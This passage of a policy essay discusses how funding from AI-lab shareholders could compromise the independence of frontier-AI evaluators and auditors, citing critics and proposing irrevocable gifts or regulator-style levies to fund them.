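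Governments have no such stake, but they have given less. The more than $200 million that Canada and Germany committed to LawZero would pay 100 people $1.07 million a year each for about two years, with nothing left for computers.

### Would overseers depend on the companies they assess?

Money from lab stock could compromise organizations that evaluate frontier labs. If an evaluator's donors hold most of their wealth in Anthropic shares, a damaging report about Anthropic makes those donors poorer, and they might give less or stop funding that evaluator.

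The direct loss might be modest. An evaluator that gets $30 million a year from such donors would lose $3 million if a report cut the share price by 10% and they kept giving the same proportion of their wealth. But the founders' pledge would be worth about $11 billion less. Staff who care about global poverty would know that publishing could cost other charities far more than it cost their own employer. That could make honest people hesitate to publish, even if no donor complained.

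Critics already question the independence of AI evaluators. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organizations that wants frontier labs to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Bak-Coleman argues that many of its members grew out of funding from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they do the most good, and have close ties to the AI industry. He points to a METR board member who was a founding adviser to Transluce, another research organization, and to Guidelight's chief executive, who had worked for both OpenAI and a charitable funder.

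Critics with different politics have made similar complaints. Crozier (2026) reports in the conservative Washington Examiner that allies of Anthropic back groups that warn about AI (*Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*). Ahmed (2026) found that a supposedly independent panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed (*UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*).

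These ties don't show that anyone changed a finding, and they are hard to avoid in such a small field. Some safety organizations have also attacked the labs. Just before Anthropic's listing, the Center for AI Safety signed a statement accusing the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about (Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). The center had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy while Moskovitz was an investor in Anthropic. But we can't infer from one outspoken nonprofit how many others kept quiet, and signing a statement is easier than publishing a finding that could delay a model's release.

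An evaluator that expects part of a revocable pledge has to keep the donor happy for years. If the donor instead gives all the money at once, and the evaluator immediately sells any shares it receives, neither the donor's mood nor the share price can affect it much afterward. Holding the shares would be the worst choice, and might not give the evaluator influence over the company. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that two charities have irrevocably given Amodei the right to vote their Anthropic shares.

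This objection is weaker for a study-only lab than for an auditor, because the lab's main job is to understand its own models. The lab might still avoid questions that could embarrass its donors, so it would be safer with several large gifts from people at different companies. For such a lab, the extra staff and computers are probably worth the risk.

Auditors should be stricter about whose money they accept, and they can be because they need much less of it. METR already refuses donations from frontier labs and their employees, and says it has more trouble finding people than money. Paying 300 auditors $1 million a year each would cost $300 million. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so at that rate a levy of less than half a percent of its annual revenue could cover all of them.

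Bak-Coleman identifies nuclear power as the model for placing evaluators inside AI labs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gets most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, but Congress sets the rules, so a company can't stop paying because it dislikes an inspector's report. Frontier labs could fund their auditors the same way, as long as the auditors' pay didn't depend on the labs' approval or share prices.
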